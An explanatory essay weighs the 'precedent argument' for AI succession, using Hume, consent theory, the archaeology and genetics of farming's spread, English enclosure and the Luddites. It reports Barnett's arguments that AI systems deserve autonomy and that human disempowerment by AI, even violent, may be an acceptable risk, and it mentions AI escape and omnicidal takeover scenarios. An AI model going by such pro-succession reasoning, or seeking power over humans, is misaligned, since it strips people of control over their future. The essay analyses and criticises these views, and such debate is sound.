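# Does replacing humanity with AI differ from earlier transformations that no one consented to?

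## The argument that no one agreed to earlier transformations either

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, either as the main holders of power on Earth or as the only intelligent beings left on it. Writers on the risks of AI usually assume that people should try to prevent this, but successionists hold that it would be good or at least acceptable. A common objection to their view is that nobody has agreed to AI succession. Some people reply with the precedent argument, which is that nobody agreed to the spread of farming or to the Industrial Revolution either, and few now think those changes were wrong for that reason. The argument changes a good deal depending on what a speaker means by "consent" and "replacement".

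### An exchange about agriculture and industry

The argument came up in June 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write. An older post by Matthew Barnett, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, prompted it. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed giving capable AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. He reasoned that an AI that can pursue its goals lawfully has less reason to deceive people or fight them.

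Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control (methods for keeping AI systems with goals of their own from escaping or doing harm), wrote in a comment that the current course of AI development carries large risks that humans will lose their power violently or without consenting. He added that a substantial risk of this could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for the benefits of AI, but he doubted that they had.

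Barnett replied the same day. He wrote that the idea of consent makes sense for individuals agreeing to specific circumstances, but less sense for a whole society. He asked whether society had consented to the emergence of agriculture or to the industrial revolution, and concluded that "collective consent is not meaningful or practically achievable in these cases." He preferred to weigh costs and benefits, and thought that faster technological and economic progress was worth the risk of violent disempowerment, even from the standpoint of people alive now. Greenblatt then asked whether Barnett would change his mind if a randomly chosen panel of citizens were opposed, and Barnett doubted that he would.

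So far Barnett has defended running a risk, not ending humanity, and he expects humans and AI systems to live together in peace. In a later essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he goes further and compares humanity to a tribe of hunter-gatherers at the dawn of farming. Farming would have looked to the tribe like a threat to everything that mattered. Barnett grants that in an important sense the tribe would have been right, since war, slavery and population replacement did wipe out entire foraging cultures. But the human species went on, and the world turned out to be larger than the tribe, as he thinks it is larger than the human species. People today face the loss of the world they know in exchange for prosperity, and he is happy to accept that trade in his own time, "just as I am glad my ancestors took it in theirs."

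It is somewhat misleading to say that our "ancestors" made this trade. One reader objected that most foragers never traded foraging for farming, and kept foraging until farmers outnumbered and displaced them. Barnett answered that most of humanity is not developing AI either, so only a small number of people are making the present trade. This answer preserves the similarity between the two cases, but it means that neither is an example of a people choosing its own future. He also conceded that the early farmers understood their situation less well than people now understand theirs.

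This reasoning is much older than AI. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued against the theory, popular with one British political party in the eighteenth century, that governments have authority only because their subjects agreed to obey. He replied that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in democratic Athens, he estimated, less than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws ever voted for them. He concluded that consent has very seldom been present, and so "some other foundation of government must also be admitted." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he found that foundation in the good consequences of having a government. Barnett likewise argues from the absence of consent to the importance of consequences.

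Hume gave consent more weight than Barnett does, however. He called it the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists. He cited its absence mainly to defend existing governments, and he warned in the same essay that "violent innovations no individual is entitled to make." Someone could therefore follow Hume in excusing an old change made without consent and still refuse to allow a new one.

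### The premises and how to resist them

Laid out in steps, the precedent argument runs as follows:

1. If the absence of consent is enough to make AI succession wrong, then it is also enough to make the spread of farming and industrialization wrong, because no one consented to those either.
2. The spread of farming and industrialization were not wrong.
3. So the absence of consent is not enough to make AI succession wrong.

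The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. But it does not show that AI succession would be good, and it leaves room for the view that a lack of consent counts against succession together with other considerations. Promises, similarly, still matter even though people sometimes have a good excuse for breaking them. To defend AI development, Barnett also needs his weighing of harms and benefits.

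His wording suggests a bolder version of the argument. If collective consent is not even meaningful for something like agriculture, then the test of consent never applied to farming, and farming no longer serves as an example of a permissible change made without consent. The successionist still has to show that the test doesn't apply to AI either.

Some critics reject the second premise, that the earlier transformations were not wrong. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on earlier technological revolutions, argues that farming and industrialization both harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. Its author accepts that the long-term results were good, but sees no reason why people alive during the transition should have cared. "Not wrong" is ambiguous here, because a person can welcome how farming turned out and still condemn the violence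 some farmers used against the foragers in their way, which Barnett himself calls horrible. But critics who make this objection must accept that two of the changes behind modern life involved serious wrongs, and then explain what that implies for people who benefit from the results.

The first premise can be disputed on the facts, since earlier changes may not have lacked consent in the way that AI succession would. A family that sowed a field chose to do so, even if no one chose the combined result of millions of families farming. Whether such choices count as consent to the transformation depends on the kind of consent in question.

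A critic can also accept everything the argument assumes about the past and point to a relevant difference. AI succession might be harder to undo than farming was, affect more people, happen on purpose, or leave no humans alive. The critic also has to explain why the difference bears on consent. For instance, why would it be acceptable to make a change without asking people if they can later reverse it, but not if they never can? In a later essay, Barnett tries to answer this objection in advance. He agrees that human extinction is technically a new risk, but argues that what people take to be the world has ended many times.

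### What "consent" can mean

In medicine, each patient agrees to or refuses their own treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes such consent as informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. It also points out that one patient with no medical training can veto a treatment that many expert physicians favor. If the objection to AI succession is that it lacks this individual consent from everyone it affects, then the first premise looks secure, because no one asked each forager or weaver to agree to the earlier transformations. But the same standard would stop most new roads and taxes, and an opponent of AI succession may not want to defend it for every large change.

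Staying put and going along with a change also doesn't amount to consent when people have no reasonable alternative. Hume compared a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country to a passenger who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The passenger does not accept the captain's authority by remaining on board, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Someone who uses AI at work because every employer requires it is in a milder version of the same position.

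Political authorization does not require unanimous agreement. When a town votes to build a bypass, the residents who voted against it had a say, but they have to live with the result. On some theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legitimacy, a political decision is legitimate only if everyone concerned could take part in making it on equal terms. Greenblatt's proviso about people "broadly" consenting sounds more like this than like a veto for each person. If he meant this, he does not require everyone to agree, and part of Barnett's reply does not apply to his view. The first premise also becomes a narrower historical claim, that no procedure gave the people affected by farming or industry a say. This is hardly surprising for the earliest farmers, since no body existed that could have consulted them. Industrial Britain had a Parliament, so the claim needs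 checking there.

Often no one can ask the person concerned for consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. She surely would agree to it if she were awake, and this seems to make the transfusion permissible. In another of his examples, a bystander holds back a stranger who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. The stranger objects, but would not if he knew. The equivalent question about farming is whether foragers would have agreed to the change had they understood it. People who planted grain to feed their children might well have refused if they had foreseen centuries of war over land, but nobody can check.

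Philosophers have two main objections to hypothetical consent, and both apply here. The first is that it isn't consent. Telling a thirsty man that there would have been water under other conditions doesn't give him anything to drink. The second is that a person's reasons for consenting can justify the act on their own. Suppose a transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. Those facts already justify the transfusion, and her imagined agreement adds nothing to them. The same problem arises for a successionist who claims that well-informed humans would accept AI successors because the future would then contain more happiness. That argument depends on the happiness, not on the hypothetical consent.

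Enoch defends hypothetical consent against these complaints, but only in part. He says people who ask for consent want what happens to them to fit their deepest commitments, and they also want sovereignty, which means making the decision themselves. Hypothetical consent can help with the first but can't provide sovereignty. If he is right, humanity still doesn't get to decide, even when someone correctly guesses what it would choose.

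Approval can also come afterwards. A child who hated piano lessons may be grateful for them at thirty. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) traces the idea to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described a parent's strictness as a wager that the child will one day see the sense of it. Farming seems to fit this pattern well, because most people who live with its results would not want to go back. It therefore appears to have a form of consent, which puts the first premise of the precedent argument in doubt. AI succession cannot have that form of consent yet, because it has not happened.

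Chwang believes that consent after the fact can carry the same moral force as consent before it, but only if the person stops minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Being glad about what happened is not enough. He imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river, when, unknown to both of them, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad it happened and still demand payment for the bag. Barnett's gladness about his ancestors' choice does not obviously meet this standard, and in any case the claim belonged to the foragers whom farmers drove out, so he could not give it up.

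Chwang also considers a person who dies before she can approve or disapprove. If right and wrong depend on what someone could reasonably expect, he argues, then someone who had strong grounds to expect her later consent did nothing wrong, even if lightning kills her first. Builders of AI could appeal to this argument only if they had strong grounds to expect that the people they affect will still exist and will later consent.

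### What "replacement" can mean

Most readers think first of killing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. When the outcome is death, requiring each person's consent no longer seems excessive, because someone who accepts losing a vote about a bypass does not thereby accept losing a vote about whether to stay alive. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) takes up the separate question of whether extinction would be bad, for the case of an AI with the wrong values. A successionist could in principle think the result good but still think it wrong to kill people to bring it about.

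Humans might instead survive but lose their power. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes a "peaceful disempowerment" in which humans keep their lives and legal rights while their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, eventually to a very low level. He would not call it peaceful if AI systems heated the atmosphere until people died, or took everyone's property. He compares it to the decline of the landowning aristocracy in the industrial age, which lost its dominance while many individual aristocrats invested in the new industries and grew richer. When this loss of influence happens in small steps, as AI takes over work, culture and government without any seizure of power, it is called gradual disempowerment.

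Consent is harder to identify in this case. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on successionism, notes that some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights. A firm buys an AI system, a customer prefers it to a human clerk, and a ministry uses it to draft rules. Everyone involved agrees to their own part, but no one agrees to the combined result.

The same pattern could end in extinction through voluntary childlessness, if people came to prefer the company of AI systems or lost interest in raising children. No one would have been killed or coerced, and each person would have consented to everything that happened in their own life. Anyone who still objects that consent is missing must mean the consent of humanity as a whole, which Barnett finds hard to make sense of.

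Humans might also change into something else, and Barnett mentions people copying their minds onto computers or upgrading their own thinking as ways of adapting to powerful AI. Those who chose this would have consented to it in the ordinary medical sense, provided they understood what they were choosing. It is less clear whether they would have been replaced, because that depends on whether the mind in the computer is the same person. People who declined might become a small minority in a world built for others, and for them the change would look more like a gradual loss of power.

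Barnett accepts some of these outcomes and rejects others. He welcomes a peaceful transition and calls a violent one a terrible tragedy, although he adds that even then the outcome would matter for the AI systems too. Farming is an awkward precedent because it combined several of these outcomes. Farmers killed some foragers, and other foragers lost their land.

Any of these outcomes could be intended or merely foreseen. A dentist who drills a tooth knows it will hurt but would gladly avoid the pain, while a torturer wants it. Similarly, one developer might build AI to replace humanity, and another might build it for profit or to cure diseases while accepting some chance of the same result. Barnett's June 2025 comment fits the second case, since he called it justified to pursue AI development despite the risk of violent disempowerment. *Alignment and succession* describes a process that might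 need little intention, in which AI researchers pursue their aim of creating powerful AI, and the AI then pursues its own aim and takes over. Intention matters for the precedent argument because a precedent for an unintended change may not cover an intended one. The first farmers wanted food, and none of them set out to end foraging as a way of life.

### Four questions for every case

Since so much depends on which consent and which replacement a speaker means, it helps to put the same plain questions to every case, past or proposed:

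- Who decided? The answer may be a ruler, an assembly or a company. It may also be nobody, if many separate actions added up to a large change that no person or body chose as a whole. Such a change is an unchosen change.
- Who could refuse? Refusal has to be possible at a bearable cost. Hume's passenger could leave the ship, but only by drowning.
- What could people undo? A change that leaves the old way of life within reach preserves option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A mistake then costs less.
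- Who was left to judge the result? Retrospective endorsement requires survivors, and it makes a difference whether they include the people who lost by the change or only those who gained.

We can apply these questions to Hume's own example, the English Revolution of 1688, which replaced one king with another. Hume wrote that the majority of an assembly of seven hundred made the decision for nearly ten million people. Those people could not refuse, because the new government punished anyone who would not submit. The change was fairly limited, since it altered the succession to the throne but left most of the constitution alone. A later Parliament could have altered the succession again, and nearly all of the ten million were still alive afterwards to form an opinion. Hume had no doubt that most of them accepted the new king willingly, but he did not think they had been given a choice.

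## The spread of farming

Farming is the oldest change that the precedent argument relies on, and it took thousands of years to spread. People in the Fertile Crescent, in the Near East, began growing cereals about 12,000 years ago, and people in other regions, including China, took up farming independently. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the change in the Fertile Crescent as a series of small steps, each of which gave people a little more control over the plants they ate. Different parts of that region probably came to farming by different routes, according to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*. The change was also slow in North China, where cereals made up only 21% of the plant remains from 40 sites between 6,000 and 9,000 years old, according to *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic*.

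Farming spread from these centers. Farmers from what is now Turkey began moving into Europe about 8,600 years ago, some along the Danube and others along the Mediterranean coast. Farming reached Denmark about 5,900 years ago, and rice farmers from Korea settled on the Japanese island of Kyushu about 3,000 years ago. Archaeologists call the period of early farming in each region the Neolithic. Before it, everyone lived by foraging, which here includes hunting, fishing and gathering plants.

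### A change driven by competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses farming as his historical example of a change that competition produced and that almost no one would have chosen. He notes that a field feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so farming societies could grow larger than bands of foragers. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and they tended to win because they had more people. The foragers then had to move away, take up farming, or die. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone in the world lived by farming.

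In this account, farming can spread without anyone preferring it. In a valley of ten bands, for example, nine might want to go on hunting while the tenth sows grain and raises twice as many children. Its grandchildren would need more land, and after some generations the valley would be full of farmers. The hunters could have prevented this only by acting together early on, which no one could organize across a continent with Stone Age technology. Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life if they had somehow been able to choose.

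The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose this path for humanity. Jason Crawford also argues in his newsletter, Roots of Progress, that a mistake implies a choice, and that early peoples could not direct the course of their societies or even tell that such a large change was happening.

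This reply doesn't answer most of Diamond's complaint. He judged how farming turned out for people, while Assadi and Crawford ask whether anyone was responsible for it. Farming could have been a disaster without being anyone's mistake, as a drought can be. So if Assadi is right, farming does give the precedent argument an example of an enormous change without collective consent, but one that most people at the time would probably have refused.

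Assadi offers his account only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Archaeologists and economists have tested several parts of it, some before he wrote and some after.

### Why anyone started

If growing cereals had been an easier way to get food than foraging, each band would have had a good reason to switch, and the spread of farming would look more like a series of free choices. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested whether it was easier by comparing measurements of how much food recent foragers and recent farmers with hand tools got per hour of work. He counted the farmers' work husking and grinding the grain as well as growing it, and allowed for grain lost in storage or kept for seed.

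The farmers got about 1,040 kilocalories per hour of work and the foragers about 1,660, so farming returned a little over three-fifths as much. Bowles then adjusted for two further disadvantages of farming. A farmer waits months for the harvest, and someone who depends on two crops suffers more from a bad year than someone who eats many wild species. These adjustments lowered the ratio to just under three-fifths.

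Recent people are an imperfect guide to the first farmers, but Bowles points out that most of the likely errors make farming look better than it was. Modern cereals yield far more than the first crops did, and recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the good land long ago. The first farmers probably had more land per person than recent ones, which would make farming look worse than it was, so Bowles raised the farming figures by about 8%. He had few foraging cases to work with, and he warns that the estimates are subject to considerable error. They cast doubt on the idea that early farmers got more for their work than foragers did, but they can't give an exact ratio between the two for any particular valley.

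Bowles thinks that people began by farming a little, because a forager's hours are not all equally productive. Someone who collects shellfish in the morning and digs for small roots in the afternoon might do well to give up the roots and tend some barley, even if barley yields less per hour than shellfish. But this explains only a small amount of farming. Once a family gets most of its food from fields, it collects only the best wild foods, such as shellfish, and has little reason to give those up too.

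Bowles explains the rest of the change by competition between groups. In a few places, unusual soils or a shortage of wild food could have made full-time farming worthwhile. Farmers moved less, which made children easier to raise, and their populations grew. They also had stored grain and livestock that others might steal, so they had a reason to invest in weapons, which they could also use to take land from their neighbors. Farming could spread this way even if it made life harder.

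Bowles supports much of Assadi's account. He says there is little question that farming produced more food from the same land, and he also gives population and fighting a large role. But he allows for more choice at the start. The family that planted the first barley probably had good reasons, and could have stopped the next year.

### Societies that farmed slowly, partly or for a time

Some societies kept this freedom for a long time. Bowles notes that many populations grew some food for long periods without ever depending on it. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller have argued that people in Britain adopted cereals in the early Neolithic, then largely gave them up for many centuries, living on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until cereal farming returned in the Bronze Age. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) write in *Demographic interactions between the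 last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* that people in Japan also went back to hunting and gathering at times as farming spread from Kyushu.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make the broadest case for deliberate choice in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that early peoples often experimented with farming without committing to it, and that some knew about it and turned it down.

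The people of Denmark may have refused farming for a long time. They went on fishing and hunting for more than a thousand years while farmers lived to the south. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) mentions axes of a foreign type that suggest the Danish foragers traded with farming societies. If so, they probably knew something about farming. Their coast was rich in food, so they may have seen no need for it, and they may also have been numerous and warlike enough to keep farmers out. We can't tell from the bones and tools which of these mattered most, or whether anyone ever discussed whether to accept farming.

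Cases like these count against the idea that foragers had no choice about farming from the start. They are weaker evidence against Assadi's main claim, which is about the combined result. A village that decided against cereals still had no control over whether farmers would live on its borders five hundred years later.

The Max Planck Society's *Modelling the demography of agricultural transitions* (2025) quotes Alfredo Cortell-Nicolau as saying that humans "were not just passive participants" in the transition. His study is about how population growth, migration and mixing between groups affected the outcome. People can change history by having many children without intending to, so his remark doesn't necessarily support Graeber and Wengrow.

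### What it cost the early farmers

Skeletons from the first farming communities tend to show more signs of childhood illness and hunger than those of earlier foragers. One such sign is a band of thin enamel on the teeth, which forms when disease or poor food interrupts a child's growth. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods, and they lived close together and near their animals, so infections spread more easily. Early farmers also tended to be shorter than foragers. Some earlier studies found a difference of about 10 cm in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, though other studies found no change.

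Height is hard to interpret, however, because it depends heavily on genes, and the first farmers in much of Europe were immigrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived. The farmers might therefore have been healthy but genetically short.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* by studying both the DNA and the bones of 167 people who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They predicted each person's height from DNA, then estimated the person's actual height from the long bones. If a group falls short of its predicted height, poor food or disease in childhood is a likely reason.

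After adjusting for genetic differences, Neolithic people were on average 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. Later people gradually regained most of that height. By the same measure, they were 1.95 cm taller than Neolithic people by the Copper Age, 2.70 cm by the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm by the Iron Age.

These numbers are less certain than they look. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the Neolithic shortfall shrank to 2.82 cm. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if there were no real difference. The genetic predictions were also weak, and in a 2021 draft of the study they explained only about 4% of the variation in height. That draft covered 160 people, only 24 of whom had lived before farming.

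Evidence from Central and Southeast Europe points the same way. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 adult skeletons from the region and describes impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. That is roughly 240 generations, so the people whose health suffered were very distant ancestors of those who benefited from the recovery.

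Populations still grew. A mother who raises four sickly children adds more people to the next generation than one who raises two healthy ones, and competition over land favors the larger group. Farming could therefore be bad for farmers and still spread, so its success is hard to treat as a sign that people approved of it.

### The disappearance of the Danish foragers

Archaeologists long argued about whether farming reached places like Denmark because farmers moved there or because foragers copied their neighbors. If foragers copied it, the change looks fairly voluntary. Allentoft and colleagues investigated this with DNA from 100 skeletons spanning about 7,300 years of Danish prehistory. They also measured chemical traces of diet in the bones and used ancient pollen to work out which plants grew nearby.

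For more than 4,000 years the people of Denmark remained genetically much the same, even as their tools and customs changed. Then, about 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed at once. The people in the graves now descended mainly from farmers whose ancestors came from Anatolia, and they ate food from the land instead of the sea. Pollen shows that they cleared old forest. Between 10% and 35% of the newcomers' ancestry came from foragers, but most of that came from foragers their ancestors had met elsewhere. Danish foragers contributed less than about 10%, and only to some of the later farmers.

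At least one local man seems to have joined the newcomers. Dragsholm Man lived around the time farming arrived. All his ancestry came from foragers, but he ate like a farmer and his grave contained a farmer's goods. Nobody knows whether he took up farming willingly, had no other way to live, or grew up among farmers.

About 1,000 years later, people with ancestry from the steppes north of the Black Sea arrived and replaced most of the farmers in turn. These newcomers were genetically much closer to modern Danes, so a Dane who is grateful to Denmark's first farmers is grateful to people who were mostly not their ancestors.

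Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues looked at the same process with a mathematical model that ecologists first used for competing species. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, the model gives the yearly change in the number of foragers as

gH(1 − H/K) − dHF

The first part is population growth, at a rate g that slows as the foragers approach K, the largest number the land can support. The second part is the number of foragers lost through contact with farmers, which rises with the size of both groups and with d, a measure of how damaging the contact is. A similar equation describes the farmers, whose numbers also grow through immigration and as some foragers join them. The team then looked for values that reproduced the radiocarbon dates of forager and farmer sites in three regions.

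On average, foragers disappeared after about 340 years in eastern Spain, 520 years in Kyushu and 735 years in Denmark. In more than half of the Danish simulations that fitted the dates, some foragers remained at the end of the period studied. The DNA suggests a faster disappearance. Allentoft and colleagues allow that small groups of foragers survived for decades and perhaps centuries, but these groups left few traces in later people.

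### Places where foragers persisted or mixed

Denmark is an extreme case. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread of farmers from Anatolia along the Danube and compared the results with the genomes of 67 ancient people. In the simulations that fitted best, farmers and foragers rarely had children together at first, but did so more often over the generations. Even then, only around 5% of their interactions led to mixing. Farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers, and the two groups seem to have competed for only about a fifth of their resources.

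That last figure is a problem for Assadi's account, which depends on farmers and foragers fighting over the same land. Along the Danube, many farmers may have settled on good soils that foragers rarely used. The groups could then have lived side by side for centuries, until the farmers had absorbed the foragers. But Tsoupas and colleagues could not identify what caused the increase in mixing, and their data were too limited to show whether it varied along the route.

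Small amounts of mixing can add up over a long migration. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026), about 20% of the ancestry of mixed Neolithic Europeans came from foragers, and the share grew as farmers absorbed local groups. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* (2025) reports that later farmers in Germany got their forager ancestry mainly from men, which does not fit a simple story in which farmers killed the forager men and took the women.

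In other places the original population remained in the majority. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, found that local ancestry stayed dominant in that part of North Africa after farming arrived. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports 4,000 years of continuity, lasting through the Neolithic, among people around the lower Dnipro River in Ukraine. Replacing the existing foragers, as happened in Denmark, was evidently not necessary for farming to spread.

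### What ancient DNA can show about violence

DNA shows who had descendants, but usually not what happened to everyone else. Suppose a forager village has no descendants among the people who lived nearby 300 years later. Farmers or disease may have killed the villagers, or the villagers may have walked north when the game ran out, or just had fewer children than the farmers did. The genetic record would look the same in each case. The number d in the model of Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues has the same limitation, since it combines foragers who moved away with those who died from any cause.

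Press releases have been less careful. In the headline of one from Lund University, Scandinavia's first farmers "slaughtered" the foragers. It quotes Anne Birgitte Nielsen, a co-author of the Danish study, who believes that the transition was violent and that diseases from livestock probably also killed many foragers. But in the study itself, she and her colleagues write, "We do not know how the Mesolithic Ertebølle population disappeared." Ertebølle is the archaeologists' name for the culture of the last Danish foragers.

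A University of Geneva press release errs in the other direction. In it, Alexandros Tsoupas says that violent confrontation did not characterize the transition. His team's simulations suggest long coexistence and limited competition for resources, but they don't measure violence. Their paper also mentions massacre sites and mass graves in central Europe from about 7,000 years ago. And the DNA of children born to parents from two populations looks the same whether the parents married willingly or one of them was a captive.

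Mass graves and arrowheads in bones are signs of violence, and ancient DNA can sometimes identify a disease, as it has with the plague that was widespread when steppe people reached northern Europe. Archaeologists have not yet found similar evidence for the last Danish foragers, so violence there is only a reasonable suspicion.

The spread of farming gives the precedent argument little support, whichever explanation of the Danish foragers' disappearance is right. If farmers killed them, the example involves a serious wrong. If most joined farming villages willingly, many of them consented to their own part in the change. Disease would suit the argument better, since no one chose it or could have understood it at the time, but accidental deaths are an odd model for a change that its makers can foresee.

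### The four questions for farmers and foragers

Among the farmers, the change built up from what families and villages decided to plant, and no one chose it as a whole. The first farmers could refuse without much hardship, because they still knew how to forage and had room to do it. While they lived partly on wild food, they could still give up farming, and a few societies did. Their descendants had less choice, because the same land feeds fewer foragers than farmers. Once a village had filled its valley, its people could not all return to foraging without many of them starving.

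The spread of farming left people who could judge the result, and most people today would presumably endorse it. But it was earlier generations who ate worse food and had stunted children because of it, and people in Denmark today are not even mainly descended from the first farmers there.

The displaced foragers had no part in the decisions that mattered most to them, which were made by people elsewhere. Danish foragers were able to refuse farming and carry on as before for about a thousand years, until farmers arrived in large numbers. Some individuals may still have chosen to join the farmers, as Dragsholm Man perhaps did, and in the eastern Maghreb local people adopted farming without being displaced. Where newcomers cleared the forest and took the land, the foragers had no way to reverse it. Dragsholm Man could have compared the old life with the new one if he had known both, but within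 a few centuries probably no one in Denmark could.

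## Industrialization in Britain

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the 1760s to the 1830s. In that period manufacturers began to spin cotton by machine, smelt iron with coke and run their works on steam. Mill owners wanted to make yarn more cheaply and customers wanted cheaper shirts, but as with the spread of farming, no one planned the combined result.

Some people in Britain did consent to important parts of industrialization, although the precedent argument assumes that no one did. Parliament decided whether a village would lose its common land, whether weavers would have a minimum wage, and what would happen to people who broke machines. In the case of land, the larger landowners consented, and the law let them decide for their neighbors too.

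### How Parliament enclosed the land

Many English villages once had large open fields, where each farmer owned strips scattered among those of others. Local people could graze animals on the fields after the harvest. They also used common land for pasture, and some cut turf there for fuel or dug clay for building. Enclosure turned the strips and commons into compact private farms and ended the common rights. Historians connect this change in farming with industry because factory towns needed both food and workers.

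According to UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land*, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure bills between 1604 and 1914. They covered about 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. Landowners also enclosed a good deal of land by private agreement, but they could enclose a whole parish this way only if every landowner in it agreed.

The parliamentary procedure removed this veto, as Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) explain in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*. Landowners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a bill, discussed it at a public meeting and posted the petition on the church door for three Sundays in summer. They then sent Parliament the bill and a list of the parish's landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. A committee of MPs checked the bill against a long set of rules,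 and the House usually followed its advice.

Parliament counted consent to enclosure by the value of the land each person owned. Suppose three families owned £8,000 worth of land in a parish and forty smallholders owned the other £2,000 worth. The three families held four-fifths of the value, so they could enclose the parish even if all forty smallholders objected. The count left out laborers who kept a cow on the common but owned no land.

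Parliament set no official threshold for most of this period. Heldring and colleagues report that people took it to be three-quarters or four-fifths by value, and that some parishes enclosed with less support. Berkshire Enclosure's *The processes of parliamentary enclosure* gives the legal minimum as a simple majority by value, but adds that landowners wanted wider agreement to avoid expensive disputes. The *Inclosure Act 1836* required the written consent of two-thirds of the interested parties, by both number and value. The forty smallholders could have blocked the enclosure under that rule, but the main period of parliamentary enclosure was over by then.

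People without land got a hearing only after Parliament had approved the enclosure. Commissioners, usually three, came to the parish to hear claims and divide the land, and anyone who disliked their decision could appeal to a court. But a family that had always cut turf on the marsh might have no document to prove its right, and commissioners did not compensate every right. Smallholders who received land could still end up worse off. Surveys, fences and new roads cost at least £12 an acre on average, so the owner of 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times the yearly income of such a farm.

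Enclosure may have greatly increased food production. Heldring and colleagues estimate that an enclosure act raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chance of getting a bill through Parliament. Their estimate for the average parish is about a quarter as large, and the economic historian Robert Allen had earlier found a difference of 1.9%. Heldring and colleagues also find that land ownership became more unequal. Historians still disagree about whether enclosure forced laborers to leave the countryside.

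A landowner in 1800 could have defended enclosure by pointing to the larger harvest, an argument much like Barnett's for AI development. But some people did consent to enclosure, through a procedure that left out most of those who used the commons.

### The Luddites

Few of the workers who faced the new textile machines had any influence over Parliament. Heldring and colleagues put the electorate at less than 10% of the population, and about 85% of elections were uncontested. Children and youths made up nearly half the population, so the share of adults who could vote was higher, but it was still below about one in five and included no women.

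Textile workers tried lawful methods. Weavers sought a minimum wage, but Parliament rejected a bill for one in 1808. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a handbill that weavers and others in Royton, near Manchester, issued that May. They blamed the war with France for their distress, urged other protesters to go home, and offered to support any remedy pursued in a "constitutional manner."

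Three years later, workers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. The Luddites also continued to protest lawfully. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, they sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials and industrialists. English workers had broken machines from time to time since the seventeenth century.

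A Nottingham magistrate described the causes of the frame breaking in a letter of February 1812. In many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started. Some hosiers, the merchants who supplied the work and sold the stockings, took advantage of this to pay less, and then undersold the hosiers who paid the full rate. Grain was also scarce. The frame breakers mostly targeted the hosiers who underpaid and the new wide frames, which made the work easier. They seldom took other property, and when one of them carried off some cloth from Clifton, someone sent it back the next day.

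This makes Nottinghamshire Luddism look more like a dispute about pay than a rejection of machines. But a reward poster from that winter describes an attack on frames near Nottingham whose operators said they earned the full price and had no complaint. In Yorkshire the machines themselves were the target. At Linthwaite in March 1812, thirty or more men with blackened faces entered a cloth dresser's house at night and broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. They threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again.

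Parliament responded with *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812, which made it a capital crime to break a knitting or lace frame and was to stay in force until 1 March 1814. Anyone who had someone else's frame at home could also face a fine and prison for failing to report damage to the owner within a day and to a magistrate within two. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government sent troops to the affected districts. After a special court sat at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men and transported others to the colonies.

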